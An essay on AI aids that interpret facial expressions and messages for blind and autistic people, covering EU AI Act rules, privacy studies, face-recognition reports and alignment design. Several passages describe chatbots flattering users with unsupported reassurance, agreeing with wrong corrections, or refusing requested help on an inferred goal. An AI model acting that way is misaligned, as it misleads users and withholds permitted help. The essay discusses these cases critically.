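Acting independently and depending on others can each be good or bad for a person. Users who don't speak in social virtual reality act independently, but platforms built around voice chat can leave them isolated. Families who need equipment for a disabled child depend on clinicians and insurers, who may take months to approve it. By contrast, people who stutter depend on others in a video call to wait for them to finish, but they helped design the features they use to ask for this, such as an "I'm not done" signal.

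Jang and colleagues therefore define dependence as a lack of power over the terms, whether or not anyone else is helping. On this view, the analyst would depend on his chatbot if he had no say in how it worked and no acceptable alternative, even if he rarely used it.

Three aids described earlier fall in different places. The placements depend on how people use each aid as well as on its design.

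| Aid | Alone or with others? | Who sets the terms? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCue, the headset prototype for blind users | Alone, without asking a sighted person | The user chooses when to hear more and what to ask about | Independence, fairly recognized |
| Superpower Glass, for autistic children | With relatives and a therapist | Adults chose the schedule, the games and the measures of success | Interdependence, mostly conditional |
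| A general chatbot, for a worker whose colleagues won't help | Alone | The company controls the service, and the workplace offers no alternative | Independence, mostly conditional |

None of these aids combines interdependence with recognized terms. The project manager could have both without a device if her colleagues agreed to say a name before each question and kept doing it.

The framework can't show which aids work. Jang and colleagues deliberately chose papers rich in theory and accounts of experience, and they call their analysis one interpretation among several. The papers were all in English and mostly from institutions in wealthy countries. People could also disagree about where an aid belongs in the framework. For example, a child who loved the games might place Superpower Glass closer to "recognized" than it is in the table.

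### When the user is confident and wrong

Jang and colleagues also give users the authority to define success, and they call this authority "telic sovereignty". They don't say what should happen when a user who has it misreads someone else.

Suppose the analyst is certain that "Fine. Send it when it's done" means his supervisor plans to fire him, and he starts writing an angry resignation. He gets to decide his own goals, but he can be wrong about her plans. If he wants to keep the job, a chatbot that agrees with him to show respect is working against that goal. It would help him more by pointing out that the email contains no sign of a dismissal and that he could ask her. After hearing this, he should still be the one to decide whether to resign.

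The case is harder if he asks, she says she was in a hurry, and he doesn't believe her. She knows what she meant, but she may have a reason to hide it, and he may remember two colleagues who got the same reassurance a week before they lost their jobs. Fricker's account doesn't settle which of them is right, but it rules out some ways of deciding. A coach who dismissed his suspicion because autistic people "can't read others" would wrong him even if the suspicion turned out to be false.

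How much evidence he needs also depends on what he does with his interpretation. He can start looking for another job on a hunch, because a mistake would mostly hurt him. If he files a complaint that his supervisor is hostile, much of the harm from a mistake would fall on her, so neither his confidence nor a chatbot's agreement should count as proof. Whoever handles the complaint would need to see the emails and hear both their accounts.

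## What rights do observed people have, and what does the law allow?

In the European Union, people generally have a right to know when an organization uses software to infer emotions from their face or voice. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans such software at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission thinks this exception can cover aids for autistic, blind or deaf people. The Act doesn't apply to purely private use, and its rules on emotion recognition don't cover software that analyzes only text.

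### Seeing a frown and storing one

When the director frowns, every sighted person at the table can see it, so she has no obvious complaint if the project manager finds out too. But a colleague who sees the frown keeps only a memory of it, while an aid might film it, send the video to a company, label it "angry" and store the label. The director could object to that, especially if the label later turned up in a complaint about her management.

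The AI features of Meta's glasses send footage or audio to Meta's servers, according to Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs*, which draws on work by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Meta uses some footage to train its models, and contractors may review it. A light shows when the glasses are recording video, but cheap modifications can disable it. A blind person who asks the glasses to describe a hospital waiting room may therefore send Meta pictures of patients who never noticed the camera.

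Techwalla mentions processing pictures on the device and blurring faces before upload as possible protections. Blurring would suit someone who wants a menu read aloud, but it would remove the expressions the project manager wants. On-device processing would avoid that loss if the glasses or phone could run a good enough model.

### What bystanders and blind people find acceptable

Bystanders are more tolerant of a camera or display when it helps a disabled person. *The AT Effect* (2016), a survey of 1,200 people by Halley Profita and colleagues, found this for head-mounted displays used in public.

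In *Up to a Limit?* (2018), Tousif Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 62 sighted people about what an aid could tell a visually impaired user about them, then interviewed nine people. Participants were more willing to share some kinds of information than others, and would share more if they had better control over that information.

In *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders*, Taslima Akter and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 250 people, roughly half visually impaired and half sighted, about camera glasses that describe and make judgments about people nearby. One version of the glasses covered only what was in front of the wearer, and another covered every direction. Visually impaired participants considered information from all directions fair and equally useful. But they were uncomfortable receiving some details that any sighted person could see, such as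 a stranger's weight or gender, because it seemed impolite. Both groups worried that the AI would misrepresent people.

The two sides disagree less than one might expect, since some users also want limits on what an aid tells them. All three studies relied mainly on described or imagined situations, and people might be less generous if a colleague's glasses were labeling their face during a pay negotiation. The 2018 and 2022 surveys also concerned visually impaired users. Colleagues may be less tolerant of an autistic user because they can't see that person's reason for wearing the glasses.

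### The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that same month, treat a conclusion that someone is happy as emotion recognition, but not an observation that the person is smiling. This is nearly the same as the distinction between an interpretation and a cue. If the project manager's earpiece reports a nod, it is probably outside the ban, but if it reports that the director is pleased, the ban applies.

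The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data; the Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. On this reading, the analyst can paste his supervisor's email into a chatbot and ask whether she is annoyed. If she leaves a voice message and the software infers her mood from her tone, the ban could apply.

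This distinction doesn't always match how intrusive the analysis is. A chatbot could make a more damaging claim about the supervisor from a long private email than a camera could from one frown, yet the rules on emotion recognition would cover only the camera. Data protection law would still apply to the email.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act covers inferring intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the article mentions emotions but not intentions, and concludes that the ban is narrower than the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The European Commission reads the ban as covering both. This would matter for an aid that tells its user "she wants to end the meeting" without naming a feeling.

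The ban protects employees and job applicants because they have less power than the employer. It doesn't protect customers in the same way. The Commission says a call center may not use voice analysis to track its workers' anger, but it may track customers' anger to help workers cope. The Commission also says the ban covers software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even when the aim is to increase social awareness and prevent conflict.

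### Which duties apply in December 2026?

The Act's rules on emotion recognition take effect at different times.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | No emotion inference at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(3) | Deployers must inform the people whom the system analyzes | In force since 2 August 2026 |
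| High-risk requirements | Providers and deployers must deal with risks such as bias and poor accuracy | Start on 2 December 2027 |

A deployer is an organization or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for a purely personal activity. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text of Article 50(3) and (5), which require deployers to inform people clearly, no later than when the system first analyzes them. The only exception is for law enforcement, so a disabled user's employer is not exempt.

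The duty is fairly light. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the deployer has to disclose that the system is operating but not why. The duty also covers later analysis of a recording. It doesn't give people a veto, though someone who knows about the camera can object or leave. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* warns that giving notice doesn't make a banned use lawful. Breaches of the disclosure duty can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

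Someone who uses an aid at a friend's party has no duty under the AI Act to tell the other guests, but data protection law may still apply. That law also exempts purely personal activities, but in the 2014 case *Ryneš*, the EU's highest court refused this exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed a public street. Recording strangers in the street with glasses could fall outside the exemption for the same reason.

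The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them for systems of this kind in a 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Models lawfully on sale before the new date can stay on sale without meeting the requirements until their design changes significantly. People therefore have a right to know that an emotion recognition system is analyzing them, but for about another year its maker doesn't have to meet the Act's standards on accuracy and bias.

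The high-risk category may also include devices that monitor only their own user. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidance would include smartwatches that infer feelings from data such as heart rate. A wristband that used the pulse of the woman with alexithymia to label her as anxious would therefore be high-risk, but one that only reported her pulse probably would not.

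### An autistic employee wears the glasses to a meeting

Suppose the analyst works in an EU country and comes to a team meeting wearing glasses that show him the word "annoyed" when his supervisor's expression changes. The glasses infer an emotion from biometric data in a workplace, so the ban applies unless he can rely on the exception.

The European Commission gives an example close to his case, and it is the clearest official support for a social perception aid at work. The Commission says that emotion recognition may serve medical reasons when it assists autistic employees or students, or improves accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. A footnote adds that such systems could help them understand their colleagues' emotions.

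It is less secure than it looks, because the Commission also says the exception must be narrow. Therapeutic uses require a medical device with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. Any use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the employer should consider whether something less intrusive would work. Smart glasses aren't normally sold as medical devices, and helping the analyst follow a meeting isn't obviously therapy. His glasses might still qualify for the exception if the device requirement applies only to therapy, but few current products would qualify if it applies to every medical reason.

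A court could also reject the Commission's example, because the guidelines aren't binding and the Act's exception mentions medical and safety reasons but not accessibility. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) makes a similar criticism of another passage, which allows emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources or affect the person's job. The lawyers could find no such exemption in the Act. A tool that analyzed the analyst's own voice while he rehearsed a presentation at work might depend on that exemption.

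EU countries may also adopt stricter rules to protect workers. The Commission gives the example of a ban on emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Such a law would protect the supervisor from the glasses but could take a useful aid away from the analyst, who is also a worker.

The deployer must then inform the others in the meeting. If the employer provides the glasses and decides how staff may use them, the employer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that employees acting under an employer's instructions and control are not separate deployers.

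The position is less clear if the analyst buys the glasses himself and tells nobody. The Commission defines authority over a system as responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, and here he makes both decisions. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* notes that an individual acting in a professional capacity can be a deployer. A work meeting is hardly a private activity, although he could argue that he uses the glasses only for his own understanding, as he would use a hearing aid. He would be safer getting his employer's agreement first and making sure everyone knew about the glasses.

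He wouldn't have to explain why he wears them. He could inform his colleagues that the system is operating by saying "These glasses analyze facial expressions", which wouldn't disclose his diagnosis, though some might guess it. Under the 2025 guidelines, the employer couldn't use the readings for any other purpose, such as assessing how the supervisor treats her team.

The analyst could avoid most of these problems with glasses that report only "she frowned". But he can probably see the frown already, so they would help the project manager much more than him. The legal distinction between reporting cues and inferring emotions therefore makes it easier to offer lawful aids to blind people than to autistic people.

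### What companies restrict

Some companies limited face analysis before the AI Act did. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering emotion inference through its general face service, which other companies could build into their products. It also withdrew estimates of attributes such as age, gender and whether someone was smiling. Its reasons included the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across different groups, and privacy. It said it would keep using these capabilities for accessibility in products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

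Some of these reasons support an exception for blind users better than others. An app that describes a friend's face to one person can do less harm than a service companies could use to screen thousands of job applicants, so the privacy concern may be smaller. But if the inferences are unreliable, they are just as unreliable for a blind user, who also has fewer ways to notice a mistake.

The European Commission doesn't count detecting a smile as emotion recognition, but Microsoft withdrew smile detection from general customers along with emotion inference.

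In 2023, while blind people were testing its AI descriptions, Be My Eyes withheld descriptions of faces for a time. That September, OpenAI published a document on the safety of GPT-4's image features. It reported that many testers wanted to know what people looked like, including themselves and people they met. OpenAI noted that sighted people get this information by looking, but it also cited privacy law and possible bias as concerns. It said it was developing ways for the app to describe faces without identifying people by name.

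People's names are among the things blind people most want an aid to tell them, but providing names raises a separate privacy problem. Face recognition identifies a person by comparing their face with stored ones. It could help a blind user greet a colleague, but it could also help a stalker find out who a stranger is.

In June 2026, reports revealed that Meta had put face-recognition code into the app that runs its smart glasses. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, Buchodi (2026) described running the code on a test photograph. The software found a face, converted it into a list of 2,048 numbers and searched a database on the phone. When it found a match, it displayed the notification "Person Recognized". Buchodi had to start the process directly, and found no evidence that it was active for ordinary users or that Meta was sending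 identities to the test account.

*WIRED* reported that Meta called its face-recognition feature for smart glasses NameTag. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that Meta had added core parts of the feature as early as January, though the company said it was still only exploring the technology. On 8 June, *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) reported that the code was gone. The software was on 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

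These reports don't show that Meta was secretly identifying people in the street. But an update could add face recognition to a colleague's glasses without changing how they look, so the director couldn't tell by looking at them whether they had it. A company's promise also protects her less than a law would, because the company can withdraw it and it doesn't bind other companies. Techwalla notes that Meta had already paid $650 million to settle claims that it broke an Illinois law by collecting facial data from photographs without consent.

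### Should disabled users have an exception?

An accessibility exception would let disabled people use face or voice analysis that the law or a company otherwise restricts. The main argument for it is equality. When a director frowns in a meeting, everyone at the table who can see has access to that frown. A rule that stops a blind project manager from learning about it protects very little of the director's privacy and leaves the project manager at a disadvantage.

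The reason for the workplace ban also fits such aids poorly. The EU wanted to stop employers from monitoring people who can't easily refuse. When the analyst uses an aid to understand his supervisor, he is observing someone with more power than he has. This argument is weaker for the project manager, who may assess her own team's work. If her earpiece labels a junior colleague's expression as contemptuous, the label could harm him by affecting his appraisal, even though her disability gives her a good reason to want the information.

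One objection is that companies could use disabled people's needs to justify products they want to sell to everyone. Glasses that help a blind woman find a friend could also let anyone else identify strangers. Microsoft avoided some of this problem by keeping the restricted capabilities inside its own accessibility products. That limits misuse but makes blind users depend on the few products that a large company approves.

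Checking who qualifies also creates a problem, because users who had to prove a disability would have to disclose private medical information, and those without a diagnosis could be shut out. The EU's exception is especially awkward because it treats access to social information as a medical matter, while many autistic people don't regard their way of communicating as an illness. The Commission's example also doesn't mention alexithymia. The woman with alexithymia might want her wristband to suggest what she is feeling at work, but the ban's text makes no exception for people who analyze their own emotions.

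If nobody checked, almost anyone could claim the exception. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by basing the exception on what the aid does instead of who wears it. For example, they could allow any aid that processes faces on the device, deletes the images at once and gives its results only to its user. Users wouldn't have to prove a disability, and the rule would protect the director better than a medical certificate in the analyst's file would. It wouldn't protect her from errors, since an aid that deletes every image can still lead its user to believe wrongly that she is angry.

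Observed people may also have needs of their own. A colleague who has been stalked may find any face camera frightening, and an autistic colleague may be more likely to be mislabelled. If one of them asks the project manager to turn off the camera for a private conversation, she could agree and ask them to say "yes" aloud instead of nodding. In a meeting of 12 people, where she can't tell who is speaking to her, she would lose much more by agreeing.

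## What would it take to align an aid with its user?

An aligned aid would do what its user asks, report no more than the evidence supports, and leave the final judgment to the user. Developers could achieve much of this with six rules for what the aid reports and an alert threshold that users can adjust. But the threshold works only if the aid's probabilities are calibrated, and no published study appears to have tested an aid built this way. The closest evidence comes from blind people customizing a photo-description app and from a test of how chatbots respond to a description of a neurodivergent user.

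### Four targets that can conflict

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the aims people intend it to have. A social perception aid could have at least four: doing what the user asks, giving the most accurate reading, serving the goals the user would endorse after thinking them over, and preserving the user's ability to judge. These aims often lead to the same answer. If the project manager asks whether anyone has a hand up and the camera has a clear view, the aid should just tell her.

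A user's request is a poor guide for an aid when the user wants reassurance and the evidence is thin. Suppose the analyst pastes in an email at eleven at night that reads "Fine. Send it when it's done" and writes, "Tell me she isn't angry with me." The email doesn't show whether she is. If the chatbot reassured anyone who asked, its reassurance would also be worthless, because he would hear it whether or not she was angry. The chatbot could truthfully tell him that the email contains no complaint and offer to help him word a question to send her in the morning, though he might still sleep badly.

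An accurate aid can also get in the way. The project manager has asked her earpiece to report only raised hands. While she is presenting, it correctly reports two yawns and a glance at a phone, and she loses her place.

Considered goals are hard to apply because people change their minds. In spring the analyst told his chatbot that he wanted to stop masking. In December he asks it to make a message to an important client sound cheerful. If the chatbot refuses because of his earlier goal, it is guessing that he would still put that goal first. It could mention the goal once and then write the message.

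Protecting a user's own judgment can take time she doesn't have. A blind woman waiting alone for a night bus hears a man shouting and asks her smart glasses whether he seems angry with her. An aid designed to make her think for herself might only describe his arms and mouth. An answer like "He's facing you and looks angry, but the light is poor" would serve her better, because she could then decide whether to move away.

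### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. The new version is organized around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and taking care. These cover all four targets but don't settle every conflict between them. For example, being faithful to the analyst's intent could mean following either his request for a cheerful message or his earlier wish to stop masking.

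A passage from OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is more helpful. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It wants the model to raise things the user may have overlooked, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, and to help the user reflect. The model should not treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one the user has already made. This supports mentioning the analyst's earlier goal and then writing his message.

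Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. The analyst explicitly asked for reassurance, so this rule doesn't decide his case. The problem is honesty, because he asked for a claim about his supervisor that nobody can support. He could ask for encouragement instead, which needn't include any claim about her.

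Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The angry email arguably has an obvious answer, since few people would mind a reminder to wait. The published aims are also weak evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version, and its *Model Spec* (2025) contained the same admission a year earlier.

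Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes wording for documents of this kind. It describes the model as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", who will often need to ask clarifying questions. Forethought also tried some models and wanted them to flag relevant considerations more often, without being annoying or pushing an agenda. But most of the autistic workers who compared GPT-4 with a human adviser found clarifying questions annoying.

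One workable approach is for the aid to start with what the user asks for, claiming only what the evidence supports. It can then use the user's stated goals to fill gaps in the request. By default, it would support the user's own judgment, and the user could turn that support off.

### Six rules for the output

The table turns this order into rules for an aid. The examples are invented.

| Rule | Example | When to adjust it |
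|---|---|---|
| Report the cue first | "The director frowned for about a second." | The user can already see or read the cue |
| Offer interpretations on request | "Do you want possible reasons?" | The user has asked for a quick opinion in advance |
| Keep alternatives open | "She may dislike the date, or be reading the small print." | The evidence clearly favors one explanation |
| Say when evidence is missing | "Her face was out of view when you finished." | A short tone can replace the sentence in a live meeting |
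| Let the user correct the aid, and keep the correction | "She frowns whenever she reads. Don't report it." | The correction is out of date or applied only once |
| Explain a norm without ordering compliance | "Some clients expect a greeting and find a message without one cold." | The user has asked not to hear about that norm again |

The first two rules suit the project manager better than the analyst, because the aid gives her a cue she couldn't perceive and she can interpret it herself. The analyst already has the email and wants it interpreted, so for him the aid should name the words it is relying on and then give the possible meanings. The third rule is meant to prevent interpretive closure.

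The fourth rule matters most when the question assumes something. If the analyst asks "Why is she angry with me?", the chatbot should first tell him that the email doesn't show she is angry. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The last rule lets the analyst write to the client without a greeting. But even a neutral explanation puts pressure on him if it appears under every message he drafts, so the aid should give it only once.

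### Keeping a correction without simply agreeing

Aids need to treat a correction about the user's wishes differently from a correction about the world. If the project manager says she doesn't want to hear about yawns, the aid should stop reporting them, because she can't be wrong about what she wants. If she insists that the director didn't frown, she may be mistaken, so the aid should check the image again before changing its report.

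Current systems may not make this distinction. In *Say It My Way*, Be My AI read the price of a dog bed in a supermarket as $699.90. A blind user asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the app gave the right answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had looked at the picture again or had just agreed with him, in which case it would have accepted a wrong correction too.

OpenAI's new guidance on memory is a useful example of how an aid could store corrections. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that a model shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. It should distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred, and must never let inferred preferences override explicit instructions. If the project manager turns off frown reports for a tense budget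 meeting, the aid should turn them on again the next day. If she asks it always to ignore frowns from one colleague, it should remember this and let her see and delete the note.

That note would also be a record about the colleague. KIberblick advises workplace teams to keep other people's personal data out of a model's memory, which conflicts with keeping the correction. A developer could reduce the problem by storing only "ignore frowns from this person" on the user's own device. But the aid would still need to recognize the colleague, which raises the privacy problems of face recognition again.

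### When should an aid report an uncertain cue?

When an aid is unsure whether a cue happened, it can raise a false alarm by reporting a cue that didn't happen, or miss one that did. Whether it should report the cue depends on how likely it is that the cue happened and how bad each mistake would be for the user.

Let p be the probability that the cue occurred, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the aid reports the cue, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Reporting is cheaper when:

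(1 − p) × F < p × M

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the cue is a raised hand. After a false alarm, the project manager asks "Was there a question?" and carries on, which does 1 unit of harm. After a miss, she ignores a colleague, which does 4. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, so the aid should report a raised hand even if there probably wasn't one. Now suppose she is being interviewed for a promotion and the cue is a frown. A false alarm could throw her off for the rest of the interview, which does 4 units of harm, while a miss does 1 because she can ask for feedback later. The threshold becomes 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

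At a probability of 0.3, reporting the raised hand has an expected loss of 0.7 and staying silent has one of 1.2, so the aid should report it. For the frown, the expected losses are 2.8 and 0.3, so the aid should stay silent. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the losses assigned to the two errors, so losses of 10 and 40 would give the same threshold as 1 and 4.

This simple version assigns no cost to a correct report, but every report takes some attention. If a correct report has a cost of A, the threshold rises to F / (F + M − A). With F = 1, M = 4 and A = 1, it is 0.25. If hearing about a cue is as costly as missing it, the threshold is 1 and the aid should never report it. An example is the woman who found it "kind of freeing" not to know that people on the bus were staring at her.

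### Should users set the costs?

The best argument for letting users decide how much each kind of error matters is that they know the consequences. A developer can't tell from a video whether missing a frown would be trivial or would lose someone a contract. If a developer sets one threshold for everyone, it still reflects a judgment about which errors matter more, but users can't see or change that judgment. Relational sovereignty also requires that users control this setting.

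However, people who can't perceive a cue get a distorted impression of the two errors. The project manager will notice some false alarms, because she stops for a question that nobody had, but she may never learn about the hands she missed. If she adjusts the aid only from experience, she will probably set it to alert her too rarely.

An anxious user might instead set a low threshold for reporting frowns. If the analyst decides that missing a frown is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to a probability of 0.05. If his supervisor frowns in 5% of moments, the aid's estimate would already be at the threshold before it analyzed her face, and almost any hint of a frown would trigger a report. The aid would then report far more frowns than she made, giving him more to worry about.

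Some of the harm also falls on other people. A user who treats a colleague as hostile because of a false alarm harms the colleague, who had no say in setting the threshold.

These reasons support helping users with the setting, but only weakly support taking it away. Few people think in ratios of false alarms to misses, so the aid could ask, "Would you accept four false reports of a raised hand to avoid missing one?" It could also replay a recorded practice meeting at several thresholds and show the user what it would have missed at each. Developers could reasonably keep a minimum threshold for claims about other people's feelings, where a mistake is more likely to harm the person observed.

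### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

The threshold works reliably only if the aid's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an aid is 82% confident in a frown during the promotion interview, where the threshold is 0.8, but only 30% of its reports at that confidence are right. It will report the frown, with an expected loss of 2.8, compared with 0.3 for staying silent. Gemini was just as overconfident about acted German voices, so this error is realistic.

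An aid that is calibrated in one setting can also be miscalibrated in another. Suppose developers test it on clips in which 20% of the faces are frowning, and half of the faces it rates at 50% are in fact frowning. In an office where people frown only 5% of the time, the prior odds of a frown fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 19, a factor of 4.75. If the faces are otherwise similar, a rating of 50% should now be about 17%. If missing a frown is four times as bad as a false alarm, the aid should report a frown only when its probability is above 20%, so it would wrongly report the faces it still rates at 50%.

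To check calibration, developers could record moments, with consent, in the settings where people use the aid and ask sighted raters whether each cue occurred. This works for nods and frowns because raters can usually tell from video whether they happened. To check an interpretation such as "annoyed", developers would have to ask the colleague, who may not know or may not say. The threshold rule is therefore more useful for deciding when to report cues than when to volunteer interpretations.

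### How blind people customize a description app

*Say It My Way* is the best available evidence on how much control users want in practice, though it covers photographs, mostly of objects. The researchers taught 11 blind people several ways to steer Be My AI, such as asking for less detail, explaining their goal and rating an answer as helpful or unhelpful. Participants then used the app in their daily lives for 10 days. The laboratory sessions and daily use produced 418 interactions in total.

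Participants mostly just asked questions, and some found the techniques they had learned unnatural or forgot about them. Explaining a goal was among the most popular techniques. Eight participants liked it, including two who at first saw no point in telling the app why they wanted to know something. One called it a "big time saver" when the app remembered his goal across several pictures. This suggests that an aid could learn a user's goals from ordinary requests, without a long list of settings.

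Simple ratings were less useful. In the laboratory, eight participants gave a positive rating, but some of them hadn't found the description very helpful. One woman rated it "helpful" although she couldn't find the door from the app's answers alone. The researchers suspect that some participants wanted to be positive about the technology. A developer who adjusted an aid to such ratings would be training it on users' politeness as well as on how much it helped them.

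No single default would have suited everyone. Participants wanted a full description in an unfamiliar room but only the answer when they were looking for something in a hurry. A man who had lost his sight later in life wanted exact shades of blue, while a woman blind from birth wanted broad colors. The app couldn't save such preferences, so users had to repeat them. It also described every picture before accepting a question, and more than half the participants saw this as a serious limitation.

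The study can't show whether customization made the answers better, because it didn't compare answers with and without customization. Participants customized most in the 24 longest diary conversations, which had a median of 10.5 rounds and mixed results, but this may be because those tasks were harder. The researchers had also asked participants to experiment, so they probably customized more than they would in ordinary use.

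One participant got a more useful answer by telling the app both that she was blind and what she needed as a result. She explained that she couldn't see what was in the frame, so she needed to know what was around an object. The app then described the nearby items more fully.

### What changes when a prompt describes a neurodivergent user

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, compared telling a model that a user is neurodivergent with also telling it how to respond. They gave 24 requests to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three conditions: with no background, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus four instructions. One instruction was not to advise users to "seem normal" or mask. The four profiles covered autism, ADHD, both together, and dyslexia, and the study produced 576 replies in all.

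The researchers separated surface changes, such as tone, hedging and emojis, from structural changes, such as headings and the detail in each step. Two language models of the same class as those tested scored the replies from 0 to 4 for advice that encouraged masking.

| Measure | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings per reply | Baseline | +1.6 | +2.2 |
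| Words per step | Baseline | +6.0 | +12.6 |
| Hedging words per reply | About 2 | Under 0.5 | Under 0.5 |
| Masking advice, Claude | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Masking advice, GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone changed the look and tone of the replies but hardly affected how much they encouraged masking. Encouragement of masking fell by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5, but only when the prompt also contained explicit instructions. Another passage of the paper gives slightly lower final scores, which also show a decrease. Telling a chatbot "I'm autistic" may therefore get the analyst a tidier answer with much the same advice.

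Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models restructured their content, not just changed its tone. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because their instructions told the models to use headings and divide tasks into steps, so some of the change is formatting the prompt asked for. An answer can also have two more headings and still assume that the user's supervisor is annoyed. For a social perception aid, the important structural change is separating a cue from its possible meanings, which the study didn't measure.

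Hedging words, including "maybe", "perhaps", "might" and "could", dropped by more than 75% when the prompt described a neurodivergent user. Models normally use these words to keep several explanations open. Many autistic people prefer direct language, and a model can be direct about uncertainty, for example by writing "The email doesn't show which." But if it drops the uncertainty along with the hedges, the analyst will get more confident guesses about his supervisor because he disclosed his diagnosis. None of the four categories of request involved working out what another person meant, so it is unclear how often this happens.

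In one example of this risk, a user wrote that their boss kept telling them to "read the room" and asked how to force themselves to act more normal. With the full instructions, both models declined to help the user act normal and offered to work out what the boss meant. One of them added, "That's a them problem, not a you problem," a judgment of the boss based on two sentences from the user.

A lower masking score doesn't always mean better alignment either. The ban on masking advice would help someone who asks how to act normal because they feel ashamed, but it would hinder the analyst who has decided to sound cheerful for one client. An aid that explains the norm and leaves the choice to the user would serve both.

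No neurodivergent people rated the replies, so the study can't show which ones they would have preferred. The two AI judges agreed well about masking but not about whether replies were infantilizing or stereotyped, so the low scores on those two harms are poor evidence for Gupta and Buryi's view that they are uncommon. The number 576 also overstates the amount of evidence, because the baseline condition had no profile, so each baseline request was apparently repeated four times.

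### How to test an aid against its users' goals

A test of the six rules and the threshold would need to measure both the aid's accuracy and whether users got what they wanted. Before trying the aid, each user could choose up to three goals and agree with the researchers how to score progress on a scale from −2 (much worse than expected) to +2 (much better). Rehabilitation clinicians use a similar method called goal attainment scaling. The project manager might choose "notice when a colleague wants to speak", which a sighted observer could score from a recording. The analyst might choose "stop rereading emails at night" and keep a log.

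Each user would then spend a month with the aid on the developer's settings, a month with it on their own settings, and a month with their usual help, in random order. Comparing the two settings would show whether user control adds anything. Because people may carry lessons from one month into the next, the researchers should also compare the groups on their first month alone.

The researchers would score cues and interpretations separately, checking cues against video and interpretations against what the observed people report afterwards. For ambiguous messages, they would check whether the aid kept the plausible explanations open. They would add deliberate errors to the aid's reports in practice conversations to measure how many false reports users accept, and test users later without the aid to see whether they had lost skills. They should also ask the observed people whether they felt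 misjudged.

The two kinds of score could favor different designs, as in these invented results for the project manager:

| Measure | Aid reports every cue | Aid reports the cues she chose |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that were correct | 92% | 90% |
| Goal: notice when someone wants to speak | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Goal: keep my place while presenting | −1.2 | +0.8 |

The researchers should test both accuracy and progress toward users' goals. The first design would score better on accuracy, even though it makes her presentations worse. A chatbot that always told the analyst his supervisor was happy could score well on goals, because it might well stop him rereading emails at night. The researchers should therefore set a minimum accuracy before the trial and fail any aid that falls below it, however well it scores on goals. Users should be free to revise their goals, but the researchers should also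 report progress on the original ones, in case people merely lowered their expectations to fit the aid.

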